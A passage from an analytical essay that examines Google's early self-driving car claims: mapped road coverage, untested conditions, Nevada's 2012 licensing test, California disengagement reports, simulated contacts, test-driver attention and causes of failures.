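The official total omits private driveways, which Google also had to map, and including them would make the share even smaller. But almost half of the total, about 2.05 million miles, is local rural roads, many of which carry very little traffic. A company that mapped the busiest streets first could therefore serve a much larger share of trips than of road miles.

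The cars had not been tested on the other 99.9 percent, so nobody knew how they would do there. A Google executive's claim, quoted in the same article, that the cars could "drive anywhere a car can legally drive" was therefore misleading.

The small map also makes the mileage less informative. If the cars drove 700,000 miles on 4,000 miles of mapped road, they covered each stretch 175 times on average. The repeated trips were still useful because the traffic was different every time. But the curves, lane markings and sight lines were mostly the same, so later trips added very little information about the road itself.

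### What Google kept the cars away from

Google's staff were fairly open about what the cars did not do, but the reasons differed. Urmson told MIT Technology Review that the car couldn't detect a pothole, or an open manhole without cones around it. Google did not allow the car to turn right on a red light in 2014, and Dolgov explained that the team turned off many abilities until it was confident in them. The team had not yet tried other things, such as multilevel garages.

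The recorded mileage includes conditions the cars handled poorly, but not conditions that Google prohibited or had never tried. Mountain View presumably has potholes, so the cars drove among them every day and the test driver had to make up for the cars' inability to handle them, though the total mileage doesn't show this. No number of miles without an accident is evidence about the prohibited or untried conditions. A prohibition does suggest that the engineers had a specific worry, whereas even they could only guess how the cars would handle an untried condition.

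Google had also described the limits of its cars to Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before a driving test in May 2012. Harris obtained the test log and related e-mails under freedom of information law and published their main contents in 2014 in *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*. The table combines this material with the engineers' other statements.

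| Condition | Position, and when | On whose word | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads without a stored map | no self-driving (2014) | MIT Technology Review | cannot |
| Potholes, open manholes | not detected (2014) | Urmson, in MIT Technology Review | cannot |
| Heavy rain | no testing, for safety reasons (2014) | Urmson, in MIT Technology Review | not allowed |
| Railway crossings without signals | the human driver takes over (2012) | Google, in Harris | not allowed |
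| Right turn on red | switched off (2014) | Dolgov, in The Atlantic Cities | not allowed |
| Snow | not tried (2013 and 2014) | Chatham, in Edge; MIT Technology Review | not yet tried |
| Large open parking lots, multilevel garages | not tackled (2014) | MIT Technology Review | not yet tried |
| Dense fog | cars "do not operate" in it (2012) | Google, in Harris | unclear |
| Roundabouts | "particularly challenging", but also safe (2012) | Google, in Harris | contradictory |

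The phrase "do not operate" could describe any of the three situations. It is enough for a regulator who only wants to know whether a car will be out in fog, but it doesn't show whether the team had tested the car in fog and found that it failed, or had simply not driven it in fog.

Almost every entry relies on statements by Google's own staff. They had little reason to invent weaknesses, so the limits they admitted are probably real, but it is much less certain that they admitted all of them. The cars also didn't always stay within those limits. In 2011, one of the project's own engineers took a car on a route that its software was not supposed to drive.

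Accounts conflict on whether the cars had been tested in snow. Chatham and MIT Technology Review both described driving in snow as untried, but *Google's Waymo Is Testing Self-Driving Minivans in the Snow* (Korosec, 2017) reports that the company said it had run similar tests with Lexuses on public roads around Lake Tahoe in 2012. Most likely, people drove in 2012 while the sensors recorded. The company described its 2017 tests as collecting snow data to train the software, which doesn't require the computer to steer. If the computer did steer in 2012, Chatham was wrong or poorly informed.

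Almost none of the autonomous miles were driven in snow. Urmson told reporters in Detroit in January 2015 that Google did not plan to offer the car in snowy places in the near term, and joked that "in Mountain View, it doesn't snow". After the project became Waymo, Business Insider reported that the company had yet to choose a site for testing in snow and ice, and quoted its chief executive, John Krafcik, as saying that "serious snow testing" was still to come.

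Google's position on rain changed. In 2012 it told Nevada in writing that the cars had handled rain well in California. In 2014 the Associated Press reported that driving in rain or fog would require more sophisticated sensors. The difference between light and heavy rain may partly explain the discrepancy.

By the end of 2015, the cars could determine how hard it was raining. Waymo's *Sensing in the rain. The limits of self-driving in sunny California*, which first appeared in Google's report for December 2015, describes cars that drove more cautiously on wet roads and pulled over in a storm until it passed. The engineers had built a wiper for the sensor dome and were working on software to detect objects through raindrops and clouds of exhaust. California had just been through a drought of several years, so Google welcomed the rain as a chance to learn. Because of the drought, the cars had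 probably driven few miles in rain during the years of the no-accident claims.

Waymo has since taken much longer to handle some of these conditions than others. In 2025 its cars carried passengers through ordinary rain with nobody at the wheel, but it was still testing in snow before opening in colder cities. It did not offer the public driverless freeway trips until November 2025, although Google's cars had driven most of their early miles on freeways.

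### Nevada's driving test

As of September 2014, according to Harris, Nevada's DMV was the only government body that had tested Google's car on open roads. The department's *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012), in force from March 1, 2012, required a company that wanted to test self-driving cars to prove that its cars had already driven at least 10,000 autonomous miles, including enough in different weather, on different roads and at different times of day to demonstrate their safety in those conditions. The company also had to demonstrate the technology, name the places where it wanted to test, and satisfy the department that the cars could handle the conditions there. The department would then issue a certificate listing the approved places.

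Google was the first to apply. On May 1, 2012, a Prius drove a 22-kilometer (14-mile) route in Las Vegas. Google had mapped the area in advance and chosen the route, which the DMV had agreed to. Urmson sat behind the wheel with Levandowski beside him. Bruce Breslow, then head of the DMV, and Nancy Wojcik, who was in charge of testing and licensing, rode in the back as examiners.

Google had also limited the weather for the drive in advance. It ruled out snow, ice and dense fog, and told the department that it was hard to predict whether there would be rain, snow, fog or heavy crosswinds. But the weather in Las Vegas in May is easy to predict, with an average temperature of 31 degrees Celsius and almost no chance of rain or fog.

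The examiners' form had a row for each kind of situation. They could mark that the car had handled it by itself, that it had needed some help from Urmson, or that he had taken over completely. In a last box, they recorded which situations had come up.

The car did very well in ordinary traffic. It negotiated four-way stops around the Strip and the convention center, stopped for pedestrians, and merged smoothly onto a freeway, reaching the speed limit. Breslow described it as "extra cautious" at crosswalks and "perhaps overly cautious" approaching some traffic lights. It also handled unplanned events. When a bicycle weaved in front of it, the car dropped back and then passed safely, and the software correctly anticipated a pedestrian who ran across the street.

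Then the car reached a road partly blocked by construction. It switched back and forth between autonomous and manual modes and braked to a halt, and Urmson had to take control. Construction zones would trouble Google's cars for years. Wojcik also noted that the car had needed help with some turns, but did not say where or why. Harris counts two times that Google's engineers had to take control during the drive.

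The car encountered no roundabouts, and the examiners made similar marks for railway crossings, unpaved roads, school zones and shopping centers. Google had explained beforehand that roundabouts were difficult because many human drivers don't know the rules, and that its policy was for a person to drive across railway crossings that had no signals. Breslow told his colleagues in an e-mail that they couldn't fail an applicant for being unable to navigate a traffic circle if the company said the car "can't yet do it".

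After a second demonstration in Carson City, a DMV committee reviewed Google's safety plans, staff training, system functions and accident-reporting procedures, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Nevada DMV Issues First Autonomous Vehicle Testing License to Google* (2012). The Prius received its license plate on May 4, three days after the Las Vegas drive. The public learned the following Monday that the car had passed, but not that Google had chosen the route or that its engineers had taken control twice. The Associated Press's *Self-Driving Cars Set For NV Test Drive* presented the demonstrations as proof that the car was as safe as a human driver, or perhaps safer. "It gets honked at more often because it's being safe," Breslow told the AP.

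A 14-mile drive is too short to support that comparison. Almost any licensed driver, even a bad one, will get through 14 miles without a crash, and this car needed its driver's help. The drive is still good evidence that the car could handle common situations on a mapped route in clear weather, since nobody on board expected the cyclist or the running pedestrian.

Breslow's decision is easier to defend than the publicity. The permit allowed Google to test its car, not sell it, and only in approved places with two trained, licensed people on board, one of them ready to take full control. Garthwaite (2012), in *Google Gets First Driverless Car License*, compared it to a teenager's learner's permit. A test can fairly be limited to the conditions that a permit covers. If the company promises that a person will drive across certain railway crossings, the examiner needs to check the person's ability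 to do so, not the car's. Refusing permits until a car could handle everything would also prevent the testing that might improve it. On this view, even the blocked road counts partly in Google's favor, because the car stopped and the driver took over, as expected under the permit.

This defense works only if the permit excluded whatever the test left out, and Nevada's rules did not ensure that. They required the certificate to list places but did not mention weather or types of intersection. A certificate for Las Vegas would have covered the city's roundabouts and its rare rainy days unless the department added its own conditions. The department had not examined how the cars handled either, and relied on Google's written assurances that they could handle both safely. The assurance about roundabouts is hard to reconcile with Breslow's understanding that the car couldn't yet do them.

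Another weakness of the test is that Google chose the route, so it could have avoided the hardest streets. The examiners could not send the car down any street they liked, because it needed a map, but they could have asked Google to map a whole district and then chosen a route through it on the day.

The permit had little effect on the mileage record. Harris found that Google made little use of it and let it lapse in May 2013 for at least eight months, while most of its testing stayed in California. In 2017 the Nevada Legislature made the state's law more specific by adding the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a self-driving system is designed to work, including types of roadway, ranges of speed and environmental conditions.

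## Checking how often a person took over

Urmson took control twice during the 14-mile drive in Las Vegas, and the Prius finished without hitting anything. That result, like every accident-free mile that Google reported with a test driver aboard, depended on both the car and the driver. A crash usually happened only if the software got into trouble and the driver noticed too late or did the wrong thing.

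A crash record shows little about the software, because it also depends on how many collisions the driver prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software alone would hit something every 10,000 miles, and an alert driver prevents 99 of every 100 such collisions. The car would then crash about once in a million miles. A car with software ten times better would crash just as often if its driver were less alert and prevented only 9 collisions in 10. Anyone planning to remove the driver would need to know which of these cars they had.

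Occasionally a test driver makes things worse by taking over. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a collision on El Camino Real in Mountain View that injured a motorcyclist. A passenger car on the left had moved abruptly toward the Waymo vehicle, and the test driver took control just before the crash. The combined record of car and driver can therefore be worse than the software's would have been alone, though it's probably better in most cases.

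Judging the software requires knowing how often people took over and what would have happened if they hadn't. Within days of the project's announcement in October 2010, a reader commenting on Brad Templeton's blog post *Google robocar breakthrough* (2010) asked, "How many times would they have crashed if they had trusted the computer?" Templeton agreed that this was the big question. Google first published an answer more than five years later, and it covered only the period since September 2014.

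### The 1,000 miles without a takeover

The two figures from 2010 come from one sentence in The New York Times, which reported that seven test cars had gone 1,000 miles with nobody intervening and over 140,000 "with only occasional human control". Google published no count of the takeovers. "Occasional" could mean one every 10 miles, which would be about 14,000 takeovers, or one every 1,000 miles, which would be about 140.

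Accounts disagreed on what the 1,000 miles meant. Popular Science's *Google's Car Fleet Has Been Driving Around Unmanned For 140,000 Miles Already* reported 1,000 miles for each of the seven cars, while *Google Tests Self-Driving Cars on Calif. Roads* reported 1,000 miles for all seven combined. Templeton wrote of stretches of up to 1,000 miles and later of a single 1,000-mile trip. The CMU Robotics Institute, which had eight current or former members on the team, wrote that the cars had driven more than 1,000 miles in total.

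The 1,000 miles was almost certainly the fleet's combined total. The newspaper's sentence gives both distances for the same seven cars, so if 1,000 miles were per car, 140,000 would be too, and the fleet would have driven nearly a million miles. A combined total also fits the ten 100-mile routes that Google's founders had set as a challenge. The longest drive without a takeover for which there is good evidence is therefore 100 miles.

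That is less impressive if the team could start again after a failure. Waymo dates the first completed route to December 2009 and the last to mid-2010, and mentions no limit on attempts. The team had also worked for most of a year before it completed the first route, which suggests it had practiced a good deal.

With unlimited attempts, even a car that often needed help could have met the challenge. Suppose that the car needs help at random moments, on average once every *m* miles, and that the team returns to the start after each takeover. The average distance it must drive to get one clean run of *L* miles is:

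```
expected miles = m × (e^(L/m) − 1)
```

For a car that needs help every 50 miles, this comes to about 320 miles per 100-mile route. For one that needs help every 25 miles, it's about 1,340 miles per route, or 13,400 for all ten, which is less than a tenth of the 140,000 miles the cars had driven by October 2010. So the 1,000 miles don't rule out a car that needed help every 25 miles, though the real cars may have been much better. Before each new attempt, the engineers could also fix whatever had gone wrong.

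The few takeovers that outsiders witnessed are no better a measure, because the trips were short and some of the takeovers were precautions. According to Templeton, sensor data from the Times reporter's 2010 ride showed that the car had detected the cyclist who ran a red light and would probably have avoided him.

### Two other measures

The share of the distance that a computer drives is a poor guide to how often it needs help. In Scientific American, John Leonard cited a figure of 98.2 percent from the No Hands Across America drive of the 1990s, in which the computer only steered and people worked the accelerator and brake. The route was roughly 2,800 miles long, so people steered for about 50 miles. They could have done so in a single 50-mile stretch through bad weather, or in 500 takeovers of a tenth of a mile each, one for every 5.6 miles of the trip. The percentage would be the same,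 but with 500 takeovers a person would have to stay ready to steer throughout the trip.

Thrun gave a more useful figure in 2013, in an interview for Burkhard Bilger's New Yorker article on the project, which Gizmodo's *Here Is Your Self-Driving Car! But Do You Want It?* quotes. He estimated that the car could go only about 50,000 miles on freeways by itself without a major mistake. "The risk is too high," he said. He expected it to be safe for 100,000 miles within a year.

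According to the same article, Google's cars had by then driven more than half a million miles without an accident, mostly on freeways. At Thrun's estimate of one major mistake per 50,000 miles, they would have made about ten, and probably more because the earlier software was worse. Not every major mistake ends in a crash, but the drivers must have prevented some crashes. Thrun gave no data and didn't define "major", so his estimate is only an informed guess. It is still striking because he founded the project and had told a TED audience two years earlier that the car "just drives itself".

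### What Google reported in December 2015

California's rules for testing self-driving cars required companies to report certain takeovers, a requirement that Google had lobbied against. A takeover is a *reportable disengagement* if it follows a detected failure of the technology or if safe operation requires it. Google's first report covered September 2014 through November 2015, when its cars drove 424,331 miles autonomously on California's public roads.

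| Event | Number | Autonomous miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Detected failure: the software found an anomaly and handed over at once | 272 | about 1,560 |
| Takeover by the driver that safe operation required | 69 | about 6,150 |
| Simulated contact (included in the 69) | 13 | about 32,600 |
| All reportable disengagements | 341 | about 1,240 |

TheJournal.ie (2016) used the total to estimate that one of Google's cars would have had about ten reportable takeovers in a year if driven the average distance for an American vehicle, about 19,000 kilometers (12,000 miles).

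A *simulated contact* is a takeover after which Google's simulator found that the car would have hit something if the driver had not acted. Of the figures in the report, these come closest to answering the question of 2010. At one simulated contact per 32,600 miles, a driver who missed only 1 in 100 would let the car crash about once in 3.3 million miles. Google's cars had driven 1.27 million miles by the end of October 2015, so a record with no crash caused by the software was about what one would expect from software that still needed close supervision.

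Journalists counted the contacts in different ways. Korosec (2016), in *Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents*, reported that the software would have been at fault in 10 of the 13 and that other people's reckless driving caused the other three. A headline reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Google says its futuristic self-driving cars needed some old-fashioned human intervention* gave 11 crashes, evidently leaving out two contacts that involved only traffic cones.

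Fault is the wrong test for a car that will have no driver, though it matters in a dispute over who pays. *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes*, posted by the Californian advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, quotes Google as writing that a human driver could have taken reasonable action to avoid the contact in these cases. The simulated car did not, so the three cases involving other drivers' recklessness count against the software even if no court would have blamed it. Leaving out the cones is more reasonable, although a car that fails to avoid a cone may also drive into the hole behind it.

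In the other 56 safety takeovers, Google found behavior that might cause a contact elsewhere, including faults in how the software perceived traffic lights, yielded to pedestrians and cyclists, and obeyed traffic laws.

### The takeovers that Google left out

Google also acknowledged that its cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, but gave no exact number. If there were 5,000 switches in the reporting period, a person would have taken over about every 85 miles, and Google would have reported roughly 1 takeover in 15.

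We can probably learn little from most of the omitted takeovers. Drivers took control to swap places, to return to base, or because they were turning onto a road that the car couldn't handle, according to Templeton's *Google releases detailed intervention rates* (2016). The software also started some handovers when there was no fault. In 2013, for example, when the first drops of rain fell, the screen showed a cloud icon and a voice warned that the car would soon stop driving itself.

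Precautionary takeovers are the difficult group. The drivers' instructions encouraged them, and Templeton thought this was right because the alternative would be to use schoolchildren crossing the street as test subjects. But Google then had to decide which of these takeovers had been necessary, and outsiders saw only the ones it chose to report.

Small errors in that sorting could change the result a lot. If Google judged 5,000 takeovers to be unimportant, but the car would have hit something in 1 in 500 of them, the total number of contacts would rise by ten, from 13 to 23. Nothing suggests that Google made such errors, but the published figures would look the same if it had.

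Google also refused to release any data from before the reporting period. In the Guardian article that Consumer Watchdog reposted, Urmson said, "Any data we would have from before that is just outdated." That is true for judging the cars of 2016, but Google made its most confident statements between 2010 and 2012, and the old takeover records would show whether those statements were justified.

### Did the cars improve?

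Google's main evidence of progress was a rise in the distance between detected failures, from 785 miles in the fourth quarter of 2014 to 5,318 a year later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's self-driving cars still need humans, says company report* wrongly presented these figures as the rate for all disengagements. When both reportable kinds of disengagement are counted, the distance rose from about 630 to 2,800 miles.

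Google's first figure, 785 miles per failure, is labelled as covering October to December 2014 but also includes September. It equals 53,428 miles, a total that includes September's driving, divided by the 68 failures detected by the end of 2014. October to December alone gives about 724 miles per failure, so the error made Google's improvement look slightly smaller than it was.

The later figure is arithmetically right but covers only October and November 2015, when the cars had 17 failures in about 90,400 miles. With so few failures, chance could easily change the count by four in either direction, which would put the result anywhere from 4,300 to 7,000 miles per failure.

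| Period | Autonomous miles | Miles per detected failure | Miles per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2014 | 53,428 | 785 (68 failures) | about 3,100 (17 takeovers) |
| January–September 2015 | about 280,500 | 1,500 (187 failures) | about 7,600 (37 takeovers) |
| October–November 2015 | about 90,400 | 5,318 (17 failures) | about 6,000 (15 takeovers) |

The choice of starting point matters more than either of these details. By Google's monthly figures, December 2014 was exceptionally bad, with 40 failures in about 9,400 miles, or one every 235 miles. In October and November 2014 the cars had gone about 1,400 miles between failures. Comparing those two months with the same months of 2015 gives an improvement of a little less than fourfold, while Google's own comparison gives nearly sevenfold. Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to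 Human Drivers Thousands of Times* quotes Google as writing that the distance was increasing "steadily", but in January 2015 the cars failed once every 380 miles. The improvement is real, and most of it came after April 2015.

The rate of safety takeovers improved much less. The distance between them roughly doubled from late 2014 to late 2015, but it was a little shorter in October and November than in the preceding nine months. Most of the late increase in their number came from extra driving. Templeton concluded that the rate was rising because 29 of the 69 fell in the last five months, but the cars covered about 200,000 miles in that time. That is 6,900 miles per safety takeover, against 7,400 in the first half of 2015, so it is more accurate to say that the rate had stopped improving than that it was getting worse.

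Simulated contacts, however, became much rarer. Urmson reported eight in about 53,000 miles driven in 2014 and five in about 370,000 miles in 2015, so the average distance between them grew from roughly 6,700 to 74,000 miles. This drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the 13 contacts had been spread at random over all the miles, the probability of eight or more falling in the 2014 portion would be about 1 in 20,000.

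The share of safety takeovers in which the car would otherwise have been in a contact fell from nearly half in 2014 (8 of 17) to about a tenth in 2015 (5 of 52). The software may have improved, leaving drivers to intervene mostly in milder situations. But changes in the drivers' habits, in the streets they drove or in how Google classified takeovers could produce the same pattern, and the published totals are not detailed enough to separate these explanations.

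Google also singled out a stretch of 230,000 miles between April and November 2015 with no simulated contact. Templeton called it cherry-picked, and he was largely right. Five contacts occurring at random over 370,000 miles would divide them into six stretches, the longest averaging about 150,000 miles. That longest stretch would be at least 230,000 miles about 1 time in 20, so Google's was longer than chance would usually produce, but much less remarkable than it sounds.

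The next year's report supports the view that the cars were improving overall. Waymo drove 635,868 autonomous miles in California from December 2015 through November 2016, mostly on suburban streets in and around Mountain View. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* counted 124 reported disengagements in those miles, or about one every 5,100 miles. On average, the cars drove four times as far between disengagements as in the first report, and almost twice as far as in that report's last two months.

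### How the simulator decided what would have happened

Google's engineers inferred the 13 contacts by replaying recorded drives in a simulator; none of them actually happened. The simulator used what the car's sensors had recorded up to the moment the driver acted, then kept the software in control. It predicted where the car would have gone and what nearby drivers, cyclists and pedestrians would have done, and the engineers could vary the timing to see whether the result changed. According to Korosec, if the software had made a mistake, they tested a correction over many simulated miles, then on the road, before sending it to the whole fleet.

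The method is strong for predicting the car's own decisions, because the simulator can run the actual driving software on the data the car received. Other road users are harder to predict, because their recorded behavior after the takeover was partly a response to the test driver's actions. Suppose another car starts drifting into the Google car's lane, the test driver brakes, and the other driver completes the merge. If the simulator replays that merge exactly while the Google car keeps its speed, the two cars collide. But the other driver might have seen that there was no gap and swerved back.

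A simulation will produce too many contacts if it assumes other people would have carried on without reacting, and too few if it assumes they were alert and cooperative. Google's totals would be more informative if it had published them under both assumptions, or had at least published the number of contacts that occurred in only some of the variations.

The recorded data also has gaps. The lidar records the street from the real car's position, but after the takeover the simulated car is in a different place. A pedestrian whom the simulated car would have detected past a parked van may be hidden behind it in the recording. The error is small for the first second or so and then grows, so the method is most reliable for situations that were about to go wrong immediately. A replay can also miss a fault that depends on something the log doesn't contain, such as a loose connection that fails only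 when the car hits a bump.

These reasons make the number 13 somewhat uncertain, but none of them shows that it is too low. Consumer Watchdog asked Google to release video and technical data from the incidents, which would have let outsiders check at least the clearest cases. Without them, the classification depends on Google's judgment of its own cars. The engineers did have one good reason to be strict, because missing a contact would mean leaving a fault unfixed.

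### What a count of takeovers is worth

Google stressed in its report that it was trying to learn as much as possible about the software, not to minimize disengagements, so it wanted cars to hand over control readily. This is a sound way to run tests. If managers judged drivers by how rarely they took over, some would wait an extra second before grabbing the wheel, and someone could be injured.

The argument also weakens Google's own claims of progress, though. Urmson presented the longer distance between failures as good news ("We're pleased," he wrote), but a measure too unreliable to use as evidence against the company can't support its claims either. He could reply that the figure he chose depended on the computer, not on a driver's mood or fear of a manager. But engineers set the thresholds at which the software reports an anomaly, so they can lower the count by loosening the thresholds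 as well as by improving the car.

Urmson also warned that progress would not be smooth, and that the number of incidents might rise as the cars met denser streets, other times of day and worse weather. A company can therefore get a better rate by testing in easier conditions. In *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*, Urmson (2020) still objected to using the counts as a report card. By then he had left Google and was running Aurora, another self-driving company.

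Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Templeton collected the figures that other companies filed for the same period. Delphi reported 405 disengagements in 16,600 miles, many of them on highways, or one every 41 miles. Nissan reported 106 in 1,485 miles, or one every 14. Tesla reported none, which would put it first in a ranking, but this was presumably because it did not regard its system as autonomous under the rules. Google's cars were almost certainly well ahead of Delphi's and Nissan's, but the size of the gap is unknown because the companies did not all count the same takeovers.

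Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who had criticized the project's early claims, called the rate of potential collisions "not terribly high, but certainly not trivial", which is a fair description of one contact per 32,600 miles. He added that the rate was hard to compare with that of human drivers, who never report many of their minor collisions.

### The person at the wheel

Google's test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond when the software detected a failure and alerted them with a red light and a chime. A car travels about 11 meters in that time at 30 miles an hour and 24 meters at 65. The quick responses suggest that the drivers were paying attention.

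But an average can hide a few dangerous delays. If drivers had responded in 0.7 seconds to 262 of the 272 alerts and in 4.5 seconds to the other ten, the average would still be 0.84 seconds. A car at 30 miles an hour travels 60 meters in 4.5 seconds. The slowest response times would be more useful for judging safety than the average.

The figure also applies only to failures that the software detected. When the software misjudged a situation without detecting anything wrong, no chime sounded, and the driver had to see the danger, realize that the car would not react, and then act. This is harder than responding to an alarm, and a driver who waits to be sure that the car won't react may act too late.

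Google soon learned that ordinary drivers were much worse at watching the road than its test drivers. In the fall of 2012 it lent Lexuses to employees from outside the project, who let the cars drive the freeway part of their commutes. Urmson said at a conference that about 140 people took part (Vanian, 2016, *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars*). One, a Porsche owner, thought the project was "stupid" and joined only because he liked gadgets. All of them promised to watch the road the whole time and knew a camera was filming them.

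Google wrote in its monthly report for October 2015 that one participant had turned around to search the back seat for his laptop while the car was going 65 miles an hour. The company concluded that people trust the technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving. It stopped developing a car whose owner would have to be ready to take over, and worked instead on one that would need no driver.

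This is thin evidence, because Google published an anecdote and did not report how many of the 140 people looked away, or for how long. By 2015 it also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since carmakers were building the kind of system it had rejected. But the conclusion is plausible. Urmson (2015), in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, named attentiveness and the loss of driving skill as problems for systems that keep a driver on standby, and cited research on where drivers look when a car is partly driving itself. He told the Guardian that American drivers were "effectively untrained" and that expecting them to watch such a capable system vigilantly was a very challenging problem. One speaker in an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible on automation described the appeal of a driverless car: "You get to remove a part of the system that you can't design."

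Better software may also make the test driver less effective. A driver stays alert when the car errs every few miles, but if it errs every few months, the driver has to stay alert through months of uneventful driving to catch a single mistake. Boredom could produce the difference between the two drivers in the example at the start of this section. Google's trained test drivers, who until 2012 always had a second person beside them, were probably much less prone to boredom than the commuters were. The accident-free total therefore applies to cars with such people in them, and an ordinary owner could have done worse in the same car.

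For the prototypes without a steering wheel, the 272 detected failures mattered as much as the simulated contacts. In the test cars, the software responded to a failure by giving control to a person within a second. A car with no one to take over would have to use whatever still worked to stay safe and come to a stop. Templeton assumed that independent, less capable backup systems would do this, and how well they could do it depended on what had failed.

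## Sorting the failures by cause

Perception errors were the most common failure in Google's test cars. In its December 2015 report, Google gave a single cause for each of its 341 reportable disengagements, and in 119 of them, a little over a third, the car had misread something around it. Google's example was a car that mistook overhanging branches for an obstacle. The table lists all the causes, along with figures for the next twelve months, which Waymo (2016) sorted under nearly the same headings.

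| Cause | What it covers | Sept. 2014–Nov. 2015 | Dec. 2015–Nov. 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception discrepancy | the car misreads an object, such as overhanging branches | 119 | 20 |
| Software discrepancy | a fault in the software, including its maps and calibration | 80 | 51 |
| Unwanted maneuver | the car moves in an undesirable way, such as too close to a parked car | 55 | 30 |
| Hardware discrepancy | a component does not work as it should | 39 | 0 |
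| Reckless road user | somebody else behaves dangerously | 23 | 10 |
| Weather | conditions during the test | 13 | 1 |
| Incorrect prediction | the software misjudges what another road user will do | 8 | 6 |
| Construction zone | roadwork | 3 | 2 |
| Emergency vehicle | for example, a fire engine | 1 | 2 |
| Debris in the roadway | a heading used only in the second year | – | 2 |
| All causes | | 341 | 124 |
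| Autonomous miles | | 424,331 | 635,868 |

Some of the headings come from California's rule, which named weather, road surfaces, construction, emergencies and collisions, all of them circumstances around the car. Google found that these seldom applied and added its own headings, most of which describe a fault in the car. Every disengagement has both a setting and a fault, but Google counted each one only once. If a car in a construction zone mistook a row of cones for a wall, the disengagement could be listed under either construction or perception.

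### What the car misread or missed

In a perception failure, the car may react to something harmless, like the branches, or fail to react to something dangerous. Google's count of 119 perception failures does not separate the two. Most were probably false alarms, because branches and litter are much more common than rocks in the lane.

Urmson told MIT Technology Review in 2014 that the sensors could not tell a rock from a crumpled piece of paper, so the car tried to drive around either. The laser's resolution explains part of the difficulty. If its 100,000 points per turn are spread evenly across 64 beams, each beam has about 1,560 points, spaced 0.23 degrees apart, or 20 centimeters apart at a distance of 50 meters. A beam that crosses a 20-centimeter rock or ball of paper at that distance therefore returns only one or two points from it. At closer range there are more points, but they still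 record only shape and brightness, which don't reveal an object's weight.

When the car can't tell litter from a rock, driving around the object is sensible if the next lane is empty. Otherwise, the car must either brake hard for what may be litter or drive over what may be a rock. The engineers can make the software more or less cautious, but with the same sensor data, fewer missed rocks will mean more needless braking.

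Potholes are hard to detect for a different reason. Suppose, using invented dimensions, that the laser is 2 meters above the road and a pothole 60 centimeters wide and 10 deep lies 30 meters ahead. The beam arrives at such a flat angle that it drops only 4 centimeters while crossing the hole, so it hits the far wall near the top. Every point it returns is within 4 centimeters of the road surface, but each measurement was accurate only to about 5 centimeters. The same is true of an open manhole of that width, however deep. At 10 meters the beam would reach the bottom of the pothole, but a car traveling at 30 miles an hour would then be only three-quarters of a second away.

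The software also had trouble with people. It detected pedestrians only as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels, and Urmson agreed that the car would therefore not notice a police officer at the roadside waving frantically for traffic to stop. Reducing the body to a column lost the officer's arm movements. The cars could already recognize particular signals with standard shapes, such as a cyclist's turn signal and a crossing guard's stop sign, but an officer's gestures vary much more.

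Waymo's cars still had trouble with traffic officers in November 2026, when the company recalled them over how they responded to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in the collision behind the recall, the car followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. By 2026 the software could read the gesture, but it apparently stopped obeying the instruction once the officer was out of sight. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6.

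Some perception failures begin at the sensor. The sun could blind the camera when directly behind a traffic light, and dirt could cover any of the sensors. Chatham called this the "bug on the window problem" in the 2013 talk that Edge reported. He said the car should respond by handing control back to the person in a sensible way. A car without a steering wheel could not do this.

John Leonard of MIT doubted that the sensors of 2014 were good enough for some situations, even when they worked perfectly. His example was a left turn into fast oncoming traffic. A car approaching at 60 miles an hour covers even the radar's 150-meter range in 5.6 seconds. A left turn from a standstill can take about that long, so even if the car waited for a longer gap, it would have to start turning before its sensors could confirm that the gap was long enough.

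### Faults in the software and the hardware

Google's cars had two main computers. A simple one with no operating system controlled the brakes, steering and accelerator in a continuous loop. The other, a powerful workstation running a lightly modified version of Linux, interpreted the sensor data and planned the drive. The most important programs had deadlines, because a correct decision that comes late can be as bad as a wrong one. A car going 65 miles an hour travels almost 3 meters in a tenth of a second. Chatham said that the team logged and fixed every missed deadline and had largely eliminated the problem by the time the cars had driven 400,000 miles.

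The 80 software discrepancies of 2014–15 therefore probably had other origins, and Google mentioned maps and calibration. Calibration means knowing exactly how each sensor is mounted on the car. If the laser tilts half a degree more than its recorded angle, everything it measures 50 meters ahead will seem about 44 centimeters too high or too low. Flat road may then look like an obstacle, or a low obstacle may look like part of the road. The car misperceives something because of faulty calibration, so the event could be classed as either a perception discrepancy or a software discrepancy.

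Waymo described in more detail how its software detected its own failures. The system ran thousands of checks on itself every second and handed over control mainly for three reasons: the main and backup driving systems had lost contact, the accelerometers or GPS gave odd readings, or the monitoring of functions such as steering and braking showed something unusual. Waymo's example of lost contact was a broken wire, which most people would call a hardware fault. Yet it reported no hardware discrepancies that year, compared with 39 the year before and the 58 expected at that earlier rate.

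The hardware may have become much more reliable, but the company more likely began to use the labels differently. The detected failures also suggest a change in labeling. There were 272 of them in the first period, but only 119 events were labeled "software" or "hardware", so at least 153 detected failures must have had other labels, including at least 50 labeled as perception. In Waymo's list for the first half of 2016, every detected failure was a software discrepancy, and every perception discrepancy was a takeover the driver started.

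This makes the most impressive change in the table, a ninefold drop in perception discrepancies per mile, harder to interpret. The cars surely got better at recognizing things, but the engineers may also have stopped having the software hand over control when its perception was uncertain, or may have moved such cases to the software category. Combining the perception and software categories avoids part of this problem. Their combined rate fell about fourfold, as did the rate for all causes.

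Bryant Walker Smith told IEEE Spectrum that he would want to know whether the car could have dealt with the detected failures itself, for example by pulling over. Neither the cause table nor the totals include that information.

### Unwanted maneuvers and the manners of driving

The label "unwanted maneuver" describes what the car did but doesn't identify the cause. A car that passes too close to a parked one may have misjudged the distance, used a map that showed the lane slightly out of place, or followed a sound plan badly.

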